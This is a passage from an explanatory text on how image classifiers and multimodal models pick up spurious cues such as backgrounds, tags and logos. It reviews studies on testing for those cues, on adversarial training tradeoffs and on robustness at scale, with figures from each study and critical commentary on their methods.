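A network that fails at a new hospital has clearly learned a rule that doesn't carry over, but many different rules would fail there. To find out which one the network follows, researchers need pictures that the candidate rules label differently. They should also write down each rule's predictions before the test, because so many rules fit any training set that someone can find one afterwards to match almost any result. In the stripes experiment, for example, the network's scores differed slightly from the exact scores that the pixel-sum rule predicted, which showed that the network was using a slightly different rule.

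### Four kinds of picture

In the fire-truck example, every training picture contains both a truck and a blue line, or neither. A rule that depends only on these two things must give the label "fire truck" in the first case and "no fire truck" in the second. The training pictures don't settle what it does when only one of the two is present, which leaves exactly four possible rules:

| Picture | Uses the truck | Uses the line | Uses both, either is enough | Uses both, needs the two together |
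|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and line | fire truck | fire truck | fire truck | fire truck |
| Truck, no line | fire truck | no fire truck | fire truck | no fire truck |
| Line, no truck | no fire truck | fire truck | fire truck | no fire truck |
| Neither | no fire truck | no fire truck | no fire truck | no fire truck |

An ordinary test set contains only the pictures in the first and last rows, so all four rules score 100% on it. Testing the network on both middle rows identifies its rule. Removing the line from pictures of trucks is not enough, because a network that still outputs "fire truck" might use only the truck, or it might also label a garden with a blue line as a fire truck.

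A network's labels alone may not show that a cue influences it, because networks usually add up evidence. Suppose a network gives 3 points for a truck and 2 for a line, and outputs "fire truck" above 2.5 points. Its labels match the truck rule in all four rows. But if a tree hides most of the truck, leaving only 1 point of evidence, adding a line raises the total to 3 and changes the label. A test is therefore more informative if it records the network's scores as well as its labels, and includes pictures in which the object is hard to recognise.

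These four kinds of picture also can't show which property of the line matters. Telling whether the network has learned "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or "line" requires more pictures, with rotated and recoloured lines.

Waterbirds, the data set of birds pasted onto land and water, allows the same kind of test with photographs. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. A similar data set, UrbanCars, contains city cars and country cars, each with a background and an extra object that usually match the type of car, which gives eight groups. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used standard training on both data sets and averaged the results of a convolutional network and a vision transformer:

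| Data set | All test pictures | All cues match the label | Group with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |
| UrbanCars | 94.7% | 98.3% | 47.7% |

A network that used only the background would score 0% in every group where background and label disagree. Since even the lowest figures are far above that, these networks must combine several cues, which is hard to tell from their average accuracy.

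Each additional cue doubles the number of groups, so ten cues and two classes would give 2,048. Some combinations are also very rare in the training data. In UrbanCars, each of the two cues matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, so both fail to match it in only about 20 of the 8,000.

Testers therefore have to choose their pictures carefully. Vision scientists face the same problem when they compare models of human perception. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, describe maximum differentiation competition, a method that constructs pairs of pictures for which rival models' predictions differ as much as possible. People then judge the pictures, and their judgments show which model predicts better. In a test of a classifier, the candidate rules take the place of the models, and the network's output takes the place of people's judgments.

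All this requires a list of candidates. Some of the methods below are better at suggesting candidates, and others are better at testing them.

### How few pixels are enough?

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that still gives a confident label. Their method masks pixels one after another, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. It stops at a small set of pixels $S$ for which

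$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau,$$

where $x_S$ is the picture with everything outside $S$ masked, $f_c$ is the network's confidence in its original label $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99%.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset contained less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 of the 1,024. Four people shown only 5% of each picture's pixels classified 19.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the table and the edge of the plate.

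These subsets are sufficient for a confident label, but the network may not rely on them when given the whole picture. For example, a line alone may be sufficient for a network that would give the same label to the truck alone. Carter and colleagues found that a second search method produced different subsets for the same kind of picture, with more pixels near the edges. In one network, the subsets clustered along the bottom border only because of how the search broke ties.

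The search also has enormous freedom. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so it may find combinations that happen to produce high confidence in a mostly blank picture, which is unlike anything in the training set. Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contain real information by training new networks on them. These are the results for ResNet-18, with 5% of the pixels chosen either by the search or at random:

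| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | 5%, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Whole | 5%, random | 10.1% |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 5%, chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| 5%, random | 5%, random | 51.3% |

They conclude that the chosen pixels are valid statistical signals in the data. The 95.0% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The first network processed each whole picture, including the test pictures, before the search chose the pixels, so the choice itself can reveal that network's label. If the search tended to keep pixels on the left for dogs and on the right for cats, a new network could learn the classes from the positions alone. The result for random pixels doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a random 5% of a picture's pixels contains a lot of information about the label.

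One could test whether a network relies on a subset of pixels by masking only those pixels and keeping the other 95%. If the predicted label stays the same, the masked pixels weren't necessary for it.

### Explanation maps and unsuspected cues

Explanation maps, or heatmaps, helped reveal the source tag on the horse pictures, but that success does not show how often they miss a cue the network uses or highlight one it ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with planted cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

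They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. This test corresponds to the "line, no truck" row of the fire-truck table. They accepted a network as using the cue if more than 85% of the pictures changed to that class, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% did.

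They then compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For pictures that contain the tag, the scores below measure how visually similar each map is to the ideal one. Identical images score 1, and two unrelated photographs score less than 0.005.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
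| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal map than those of the network that used it. So a bright spot on a tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The maps were also unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

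Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may have only pictures without one, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for such pictures. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem, though their figures are less clear. For hands, they found similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four methods, which they class as weak, so the two networks' maps did look different. But a user would normally have only one of the networks, and a difference between maps doesn't show what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

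The stronger evidence comes from a study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

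Participants who did not know about possible cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions, and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three explanations. Those who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound classifier a 3. When the researchers told participants about the possible cues, only those with TCAV rated the faulty classifier below the middle, at 2.

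TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. A person who suspects a particular tag can also paste it into other pictures and count how many labels change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to establish whether a network relied on a tag. Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting what to paste, but they can miss a cue whose absence changes the label, as Grad-CAM did when a network mislabelled sheep that lacked the red square.

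### Pictures that a network treats as the same

One can also look for what a network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created pairs of pictures that look different but produce almost the same activity inside a network. They call the artificial picture in each pair a model metamer. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where two different mixtures of light can look identical to people.

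To make a metamer, the researchers first recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of the network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The later stages receive only this activity, so they respond in the same way, and the network gives both pictures the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activity matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

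People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised many of those made from early stages, but did little better than chance (about 6%) on those made from the latest stages of ten standard networks. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise.

A metamer can rule out some accounts of what a network uses. If a picture with no visible truck produces the same late-stage activity as a photograph of one, the network does not need the truck's visible outline to give the label "truck". If a network used only the blue line, we would expect its metamers to contain a line somewhere in the noise but no truck. But when people recognize nothing in the noise, the metamer does not show which pattern the network uses.

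Metamers are also very different from ordinary photographs, as are the pictures that artificial evolution produced for AlexNet. A network could use the truck's shape in every real photograph and still classify some peculiar noise as a truck. How recognisable the metamers are also depends partly on the search method. When the search favoured smooth pictures, one network's metamers became easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

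The method gives information that other tests miss. Training on pictures repainted in random styles makes networks prefer shape to texture, yet Feather and colleagues found that the metamers of such networks were just as hard for people to recognise. A preference for texture therefore cannot be the only difference between these networks and people. Adversarial training made the metamers considerably easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the networks. Other networks also often failed to recognise the metamers that people could not, so part of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network.

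Recognisable metamers would show that changes which don't affect the network's response also leave an image recognisable to people. They would not prove that the network responds to images as people do, because it might still respond to changes that people ignore, as it does when a faint adversarial perturbation changes its label.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment that changes one feature of a picture and leaves the rest alone can show that the feature causes a change in the output. It is hard to think of the right features and to edit them cleanly. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) automated much of this work with a tool called Detect, which they describe in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*.

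Detect uses StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic pictures from thousands of adjustable numbers. Many of these numbers each control one visible attribute, such as the height of the eyebrows or the direction of the light. Detect generates a face and calculates which numbers most strongly affect the classifier's score. It changes them one at a time and records every change that lowers the score by more than 40%. A second AI model that can interpret pictures and text then compares the faces before and after each change and judges whether the change is relevant to the task. If it is not, Detect flags the feature as spurious.

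Two networks that detect whether a person is wearing glasses had similar accuracy, 99.70% for ResNet-50 and 99.17% for a vision transformer called SWAG, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them. But the share of influential features that concerned glasses was 0.65 for ResNet-50 and only 0.41 for SWAG. ResNet-50 also responded to eyebrows and clothing, and SWAG to lighting and the width of the face.

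The exact shares are less reliable than the ranking. For SWAG, the tool counted 39 relevant and 56 spurious features, although there were only 60 features. It must have put at least 35 of them in both categories, presumably because the same adjustment affected glasses in some faces and something else in others. Counting altered pictures instead of features changes the shares to 0.79 and 0.33. The analysis also leaves out features that influenced only a single face, which account for about two thirds of SWAG's influential changes.

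Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN does not separate attributes perfectly. Adding glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows, so a change in the score can have more than one cause. A lower score also does not necessarily mean that the network labels the image wrongly. Some judgments about relevance are debatable too. The tool flagged frame style as spurious for ResNet-50, but a network that detects glasses has some reason to respond to their frames.

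The method still has a clear advantage over heatmaps for finding candidate cues. When Chen and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for the same task, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for aeroplanes, the maps kept highlighting the area around the eyes. They didn't show whether the network was responding to the glasses or to something beside them, whereas changing only the eyebrows tests this directly. However, the method can find only cues that its generator can vary, so it cannot reveal that a classifier relies on hospital tags if the generator never produces them.

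### Removing a cue inside the network

Some researchers intervene on a network's internal activity instead of the picture. Wang and Lu's results show how such a test can miss a cue that matters. They took a picture and a version without the cue, such as the same bird on a different background, and ran both through the network. At one layer, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the cue-free version, and then let the network finish. Let $z(x)$ be the original score for the predicted class, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ the score for the cue-free picture, and $z_l$ the score after a replacement at layer $l$. They measured the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removed:

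$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the replacement had the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means that it had no effect. In 86% to 93% of the cases where the cue had a clear effect, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested. This typically began about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. Replacing a larger area delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

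Suppose removing a water background from a picture lowers the "waterbird" score by 2 points, but replacing the background's activity in a late layer lowers it by only 0.2. Someone who ran only the second test would conclude that the background hardly matters, when its real effect is ten times as large. A small effect in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a cue.

Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use cues after their removal, which is easy to misread because the cue is still in the picture that the network receives. Their results do not count against deleting a cue from the picture itself, since they judge every internal replacement by comparing it with that deletion.

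### Controls

Deleting part of a picture removes information and makes the picture look unusual, and either effect can lower accuracy. For random pixels, training on the altered pictures raised accuracy on them from 10.1% to 51.3%, so at least 41 of the 85 percentage points that the first network lost were not due to missing information.

A natural-looking replacement reduces this problem. Wang and Lu replaced backgrounds with real ones instead of black or blurred areas, and removed the extra objects in UrbanCars by restoring the background behind them. But replacing water with land adds evidence for a landbird as well as removing evidence for a waterbird. To see whether this mattered, they also chose backgrounds without regard to the type of bird or car. The layer at which a cue became hard to remove varied between pictures in much the same way with both kinds of replacement, with a rank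 correlation of 0.79. Like Xiao and colleagues, they also replaced backgrounds with others of the same kind, such as one stretch of water with another, to separate the effects of editing from those of the cue.

Testers should also train a comparison network on the same pictures without the cue. In the fire-truck example, they would erase the blue lines from the training set, train a new network and then add lines to its test pictures. If the added lines make the new network label gardens as fire trucks too, the first network's errors do not show that it learned the line from its training data. The comparison also shows whether a network can learn to recognise trucks from these pictures at all, which the stripes experiment did not check. Retraining on pictures with deleted regions is a different test, which shows what information remains in the data but not what the original network used.

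Testing one trained network is not enough, because the random starting point affects what a network learns. When Carter and colleagues reduced test pictures to the 5% of pixels chosen for one ResNet-18, that network labelled 94.8% of the pictures correctly. A second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different starting point, labelled 25.8% correctly. Even three networks, a common number in such experiments, leave much uncertainty. If only 37% of the networks produced by a training method used the line, all three would still use it in about one experiment in 20. With ten networks, all ten would use it equally often if the method's rate were 74%.

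Finally, a test needs a negative control, a case in which it should find nothing. One option is an edit that shouldn't matter, such as adding a green smudge the same size as the blue line. If the smudge also produces the label "fire truck", the network may be reacting to any added mark. Another option is a network known to ignore the cue, like the ones used to expose the false alarms in the explanation maps. Such a network is fairly easy to get when the experimenters planted the cue themselves. With ordinary photographs, they would have to remove the cue from thousands of training pictures without leaving traces that could become a new cue.

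## Does a more stable or a larger model avoid false structures?

A network can learn a false structure and still be stable if the cue it relies on is large enough, such as a big white watermark on every horse picture. This counts against a conjecture by Thesing and colleagues that networks will stay unstable until training stops them from learning false structures. If the conjecture were true, any stable network should be free of them.

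Shah and colleagues adversarially trained networks on joined pictures, and the networks resisted attacks while still using only the digit. Adversarial training can therefore remove instability while leaving a false structure in place, and it may even make a network more likely to learn one.

### Why adversarial training can favour a false cue

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this for linear models. Their data have core features, which determine the correct output, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. Without attacks, the best weights ignore the spurious features. When an attacker may change the input by up to $\epsilon$, the expected loss for weights $\theta$ becomes

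$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, and $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most an attack can shift the output. The second quantity can make spurious features worth using.

When a core cue $x_1$ and a spurious cue $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, every rule $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ gives the same outputs on that data. An attack of total length $\epsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, which is $\epsilon$ for the core cue alone and $0.71\epsilon$ for an equal mixture. Adversarial training therefore favours the mixture, which gives wrong outputs when the two cues differ.

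If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the shift is $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, and mixing gives no advantage, but using a larger spurious cue does. If $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, the rule $x_2/3$ gives the same outputs as $x_1$, and an attack can shift it only a third as far. A big watermark is hard to attack for the same reason.

To see whether real networks follow this pattern, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained against attacks with a limit on total length and half against attacks with a limit on each pixel value. Using Xiao and colleagues' pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in standard networks for nine of the ten networks trained with length limits, but for only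 five of the ten trained with pixel limits. For one ResNet-50 trained with a length limit, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50.

The results for Waterbirds were similar. Unusual backgrounds did more damage to all ten networks trained with length limits, and to six of the ten trained with pixel limits, than to standard networks. So the evidence is good for length limits and weak for pixel limits, roughly as the linear theory predicts.

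Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, so they might do worse on any difficult test. Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two further sets of pictures. On pictures with blur or noise, which damage the object and its background alike, all the networks kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share. This suggests that they depend more on context, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint. A greater dependence on context would help explain why an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worst when Neuhaus and colleagues tested networks on bird feeders and similar cues.

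A false cue can even make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most pictures from the other five a slight green one. When they tested the networks on pictures with the same tints, the networks were more accurate under attack the more closely tint and class agreed. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large as the gain without an attack. Removing the false cue from the training data would therefore have made the networks easier to fool, contrary to what one would expect from the conjecture.

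### Changes that should alter the label

Suppose a network with the false rule $g$ correctly labels a picture of a fire truck. Changing the picture can make $g$ wrong in two ways. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's label while the picture still shows a fire truck. The other kind of change replaces the fire truck with something else while the network's label stays the same. Adversarial training deals only with the first kind of error, and Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the second in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018).

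Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers without losing any information, so it can also run backwards and turn the list back into the picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers are the class scores, and the network does not use the rest to choose a label. They took the class scores from one picture and all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

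This classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 (24.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). An approximate version of the method also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. The metamers that Feather and colleagues made from late stages often looked like noise, but these pictures resemble photographs of the wrong object. They are still artificial, and the combination of numbers behind them may never occur in a real photograph.

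A simpler task shows how a network can be accurate while ignoring much of what determines the label. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions, labeled by whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. A rule that adds up the squares of only 40 coordinates would typically get about 0.4 for the small sphere and 40 for the large one, so it would almost never misclassify a random point. But it would misclassify a point on the large sphere whose length lies almost entirely in the other 60 coordinates. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to 100% accuracy on this task, then found they could move points from the small sphere to the large one without changing the network's classification.

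They blame the usual loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. Their alternative adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the numbers that the first one does not use. The network learns to make this impossible, so information about the label has to go into the class scores.

To test the new loss, they added cues to pictures of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own kind of background texture. With the cues in place, every error rate was below 1%. The table shows the error rates after they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

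| Network | Loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | usual | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | usual | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network | new | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 and 28 percentage points, but those figures compare the invertible network with the ResNet. With the same type of network, the new loss improved the results by 22 and 14 points. The remaining errors are very high for such an easy task.

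Adversarial training can make this second kind of error more common, so too much stability can create a false structure. The training uses the same limit on alterations for every picture, but for some pictures a small alteration changes the true label. If an alteration within the limit turns a 3 into an 8, a network that is stable within the limit gives both pictures the same label and gets at least one of them wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that such alterations exist within the limits used, and that classifiers trained to be stable were more vulnerable to them than ordinary classifiers.

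### How stable are the best classifiers?

Researchers usually compare adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A common standard matters because researchers used to overestimate their own defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended networks and found most of the earlier figures were more than 10 percentage points too high.

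Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 networks in this ranking with ordinary ones. The table shows the network with the highest accuracy under attack in each category, and the best accuracy of any ordinary network without an attack:

| Pictures | Limit on the attack | Most stable network, no attack | Most stable network, attacked | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
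| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 brightness steps per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 brightness steps per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Under attacks of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best network in the table is about 16 percentage points more accurate than the one that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2019. All the networks in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so more recent improvements may be missing.

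Stability also lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. The networks in the ranking score on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

The ranking doesn't show the exact gap between people and networks because it has no scores for people. Attacks within these limits still make the best networks lose about a fifth of their correct answers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. People might lose some accuracy too, especially on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are so small that changing values by 8 brightness steps can obscure detail. On ImageNet, each value changes by at most 1.6% of the brightness range, and such small changes seem very unlikely to make a fifth of the objects unrecognisable to a person.

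A high score also applies only to the kind of attack tested. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended networks. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each network, accuracy fell below random guessing.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Larger networks and training sets might avoid false structures in another way, because more pictures should include more exceptions to any misleading cue. CLIP is a good test case because it has versions of many sizes, trained on different datasets. It classifies a picture by comparing it with short captions, such as "a photo of a vulture", and choosing the closest match.

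Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they used one version of CLIP to find a background on which it did well and another on which it did badly. This version recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but only 41.8% in trees. They then tested other networks on the same 13,100 pictures. The last column below is calculated from their results and shows how many times more errors each network made on the harder backgrounds:

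| Network | Training pictures | Easier background | Harder background | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 1.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 1 billion, carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 5 billion, carefully filtered | 88.6% | 79.1% | 1.8 |
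| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 1.7 |

The first three networks in the table are in order of size. The largest of them drops 10.6 percentage points on the harder backgrounds, about half as much as the smallest. Filtering the training pictures also helps, but adding more does little. Going from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop for the smallest network in the table only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

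However, the last column hardly changes. Larger networks make fewer mistakes on every background, but a harder background still nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they adjust for overall accuracy, so the choice of adjustment matters. The problem clearly shrinks with scale in absolute terms, but it is less clear that larger networks give the background less weight.

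Wang and colleagues also conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. That comparison is biased against CLIP, because they chose the backgrounds to expose the weaknesses of a CLIP network. The network they used to choose them loses 30.2 points, while two others of the same size and design, trained on different pictures, lose about 24. Backgrounds chosen to expose the weaknesses of an ImageNet network might well reverse the ranking.

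An older test gives another reason to doubt that more data is enough. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. A modified version called CLIPpy, trained on 12 million pictures, was less sensitive to the background.

### Are the backgrounds really to blame?

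Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that the wildlife photographs measure reliance on backgrounds. They grouped similar patches of each picture, blocked one group at a time inside CLIP, and measured how much the match with the chosen caption weakened. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the most influential patches lay mainly in the background. Only 6.2% of mistakes on the easier backgrounds and 7.3% on the harder ones met this test. In most mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

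By these figures, background-driven mistakes affected about 2.0% of the pictures with easier backgrounds and 3.4% of those with harder ones. That increase would explain only about a tenth of the fall in accuracy. But like Grad-CAM on the sheep without a red square, the method can miss mistakes made because a familiar cue is absent. If CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear" because there is no snow, the most influential patches may still be on the animal.

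In a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing program to give each object 20 different backgrounds. The accuracy of one CLIP network fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The test did not include edited pictures with new but typical backgrounds, so some of the loss may come from the editing itself.

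Among the 18 versions of CLIP tested, larger ones were generally more accurate on the edited pictures, but the background caused a similar share of their mistakes. This agrees with the wildlife results. An early medium-sized version scored 52.2%, and the background caused 15.6% of its mistakes. The best version, which is much larger, scored 65.2%, and the background caused 15.9% of its mistakes. When the researchers also made the objects smaller, the best version's accuracy fell to 39.3%, and the share of its mistakes caused by the background rose to 30.4%.

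### Text, logos and people

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for false cues in networks trained without class labels. Their method marks the parts of two pictures that make a network treat the pictures as similar.

They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate on a mixture of two X-ray collections, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. One collection contained only negative X-rays, and the classifier got them all right. In the other, which had both positive and negative cases, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones. PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar largely because both had written notes on them.

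Ordinary CLIP also relied on text, matching pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, much as the older classifier had used the tag on the horse pictures. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture, accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, used the truck itself. But in pictures of people holding fish, they responded to the people. Their accuracy at naming the fish fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points when all the pictures contained people and each class was equally common.

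The different results suggest that the training task affects which cue a network learns. Text in a picture often helps CLIP find the matching caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of one picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. Both cues would still help if the networks were trained on more pictures for the same task.

*From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP networks automatically and found more than 220 cases in which something other than the intended object raised the score for a class. Some involved objects that often appear together, and others involved writing in the picture or ambiguous words, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real examples from misleading pictures. CLIP also resisted misleading objects better than simple classifiers did, but writing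 and ambiguous words remained serious weaknesses. A model that learns from captions may avoid some of the cues that mislead ordinary classifiers but acquire new ones from language.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, and many have a CLIP-type network as their visual part. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether misleading cues affect their answers. For each object, a language model suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a street with a fire hydrant. An object detector then found photographs with and without each cue, and the researchers asked the models whether the object was present. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes:

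| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

These are the same four kinds of picture as in the fire-truck test, and the models behave as if they add up evidence from the object and the cue. The figures show particularly strong effects because Hosseini and colleagues report only the most influential cue for each object. They also selected existing photographs instead of editing them, so a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for other reasons, such as its size or the lighting.

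Qwen3.5, from 2026, does better here than the older Qwen2-VL but worse on ImageNet photographs, where it recognised fewer objects without the cue (83.3%, compared with 91.7%) and more often reported an object when only the cue was present (18.8%, compared with 12.1%). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, since the strongest cue can differ from one model to another. The figures do show that the problem still exists in a recent model. They tested a version of Qwen3.5 with only 9 billion parameters, so much larger current models may behave differently.

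Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe the picture before answering, it reported absent objects in 4.0% of pictures with a misleading cue, down from 9.5%. But it also recognised only 82.3% of real objects without their usual cue, down from 91.9%. The model had apparently become more reluctant to answer "yes", without getting better at distinguishing the object from the cue. Telling the models which cue to watch for did not solve the problem either. Simple classifiers that used only the output of a visual network showed a similar dependence on cues, so at least part of the problem arises before the language model processes the picture.

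In another test, the researchers removed the parts of the picture that contained the object before the visual network processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The shape of the missing area may have revealed the object in some cases, but that would not by itself explain the difference between the two figures. When the whole picture was black, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 5.5% of the time and Llama-3.2 4.0%, while LLaVA-1.6 never did. A black picture contains no misleading object or background, so something else must cause those answers, such as a general tendency to answer "yes".

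## Are these structures false, or only different from ours?

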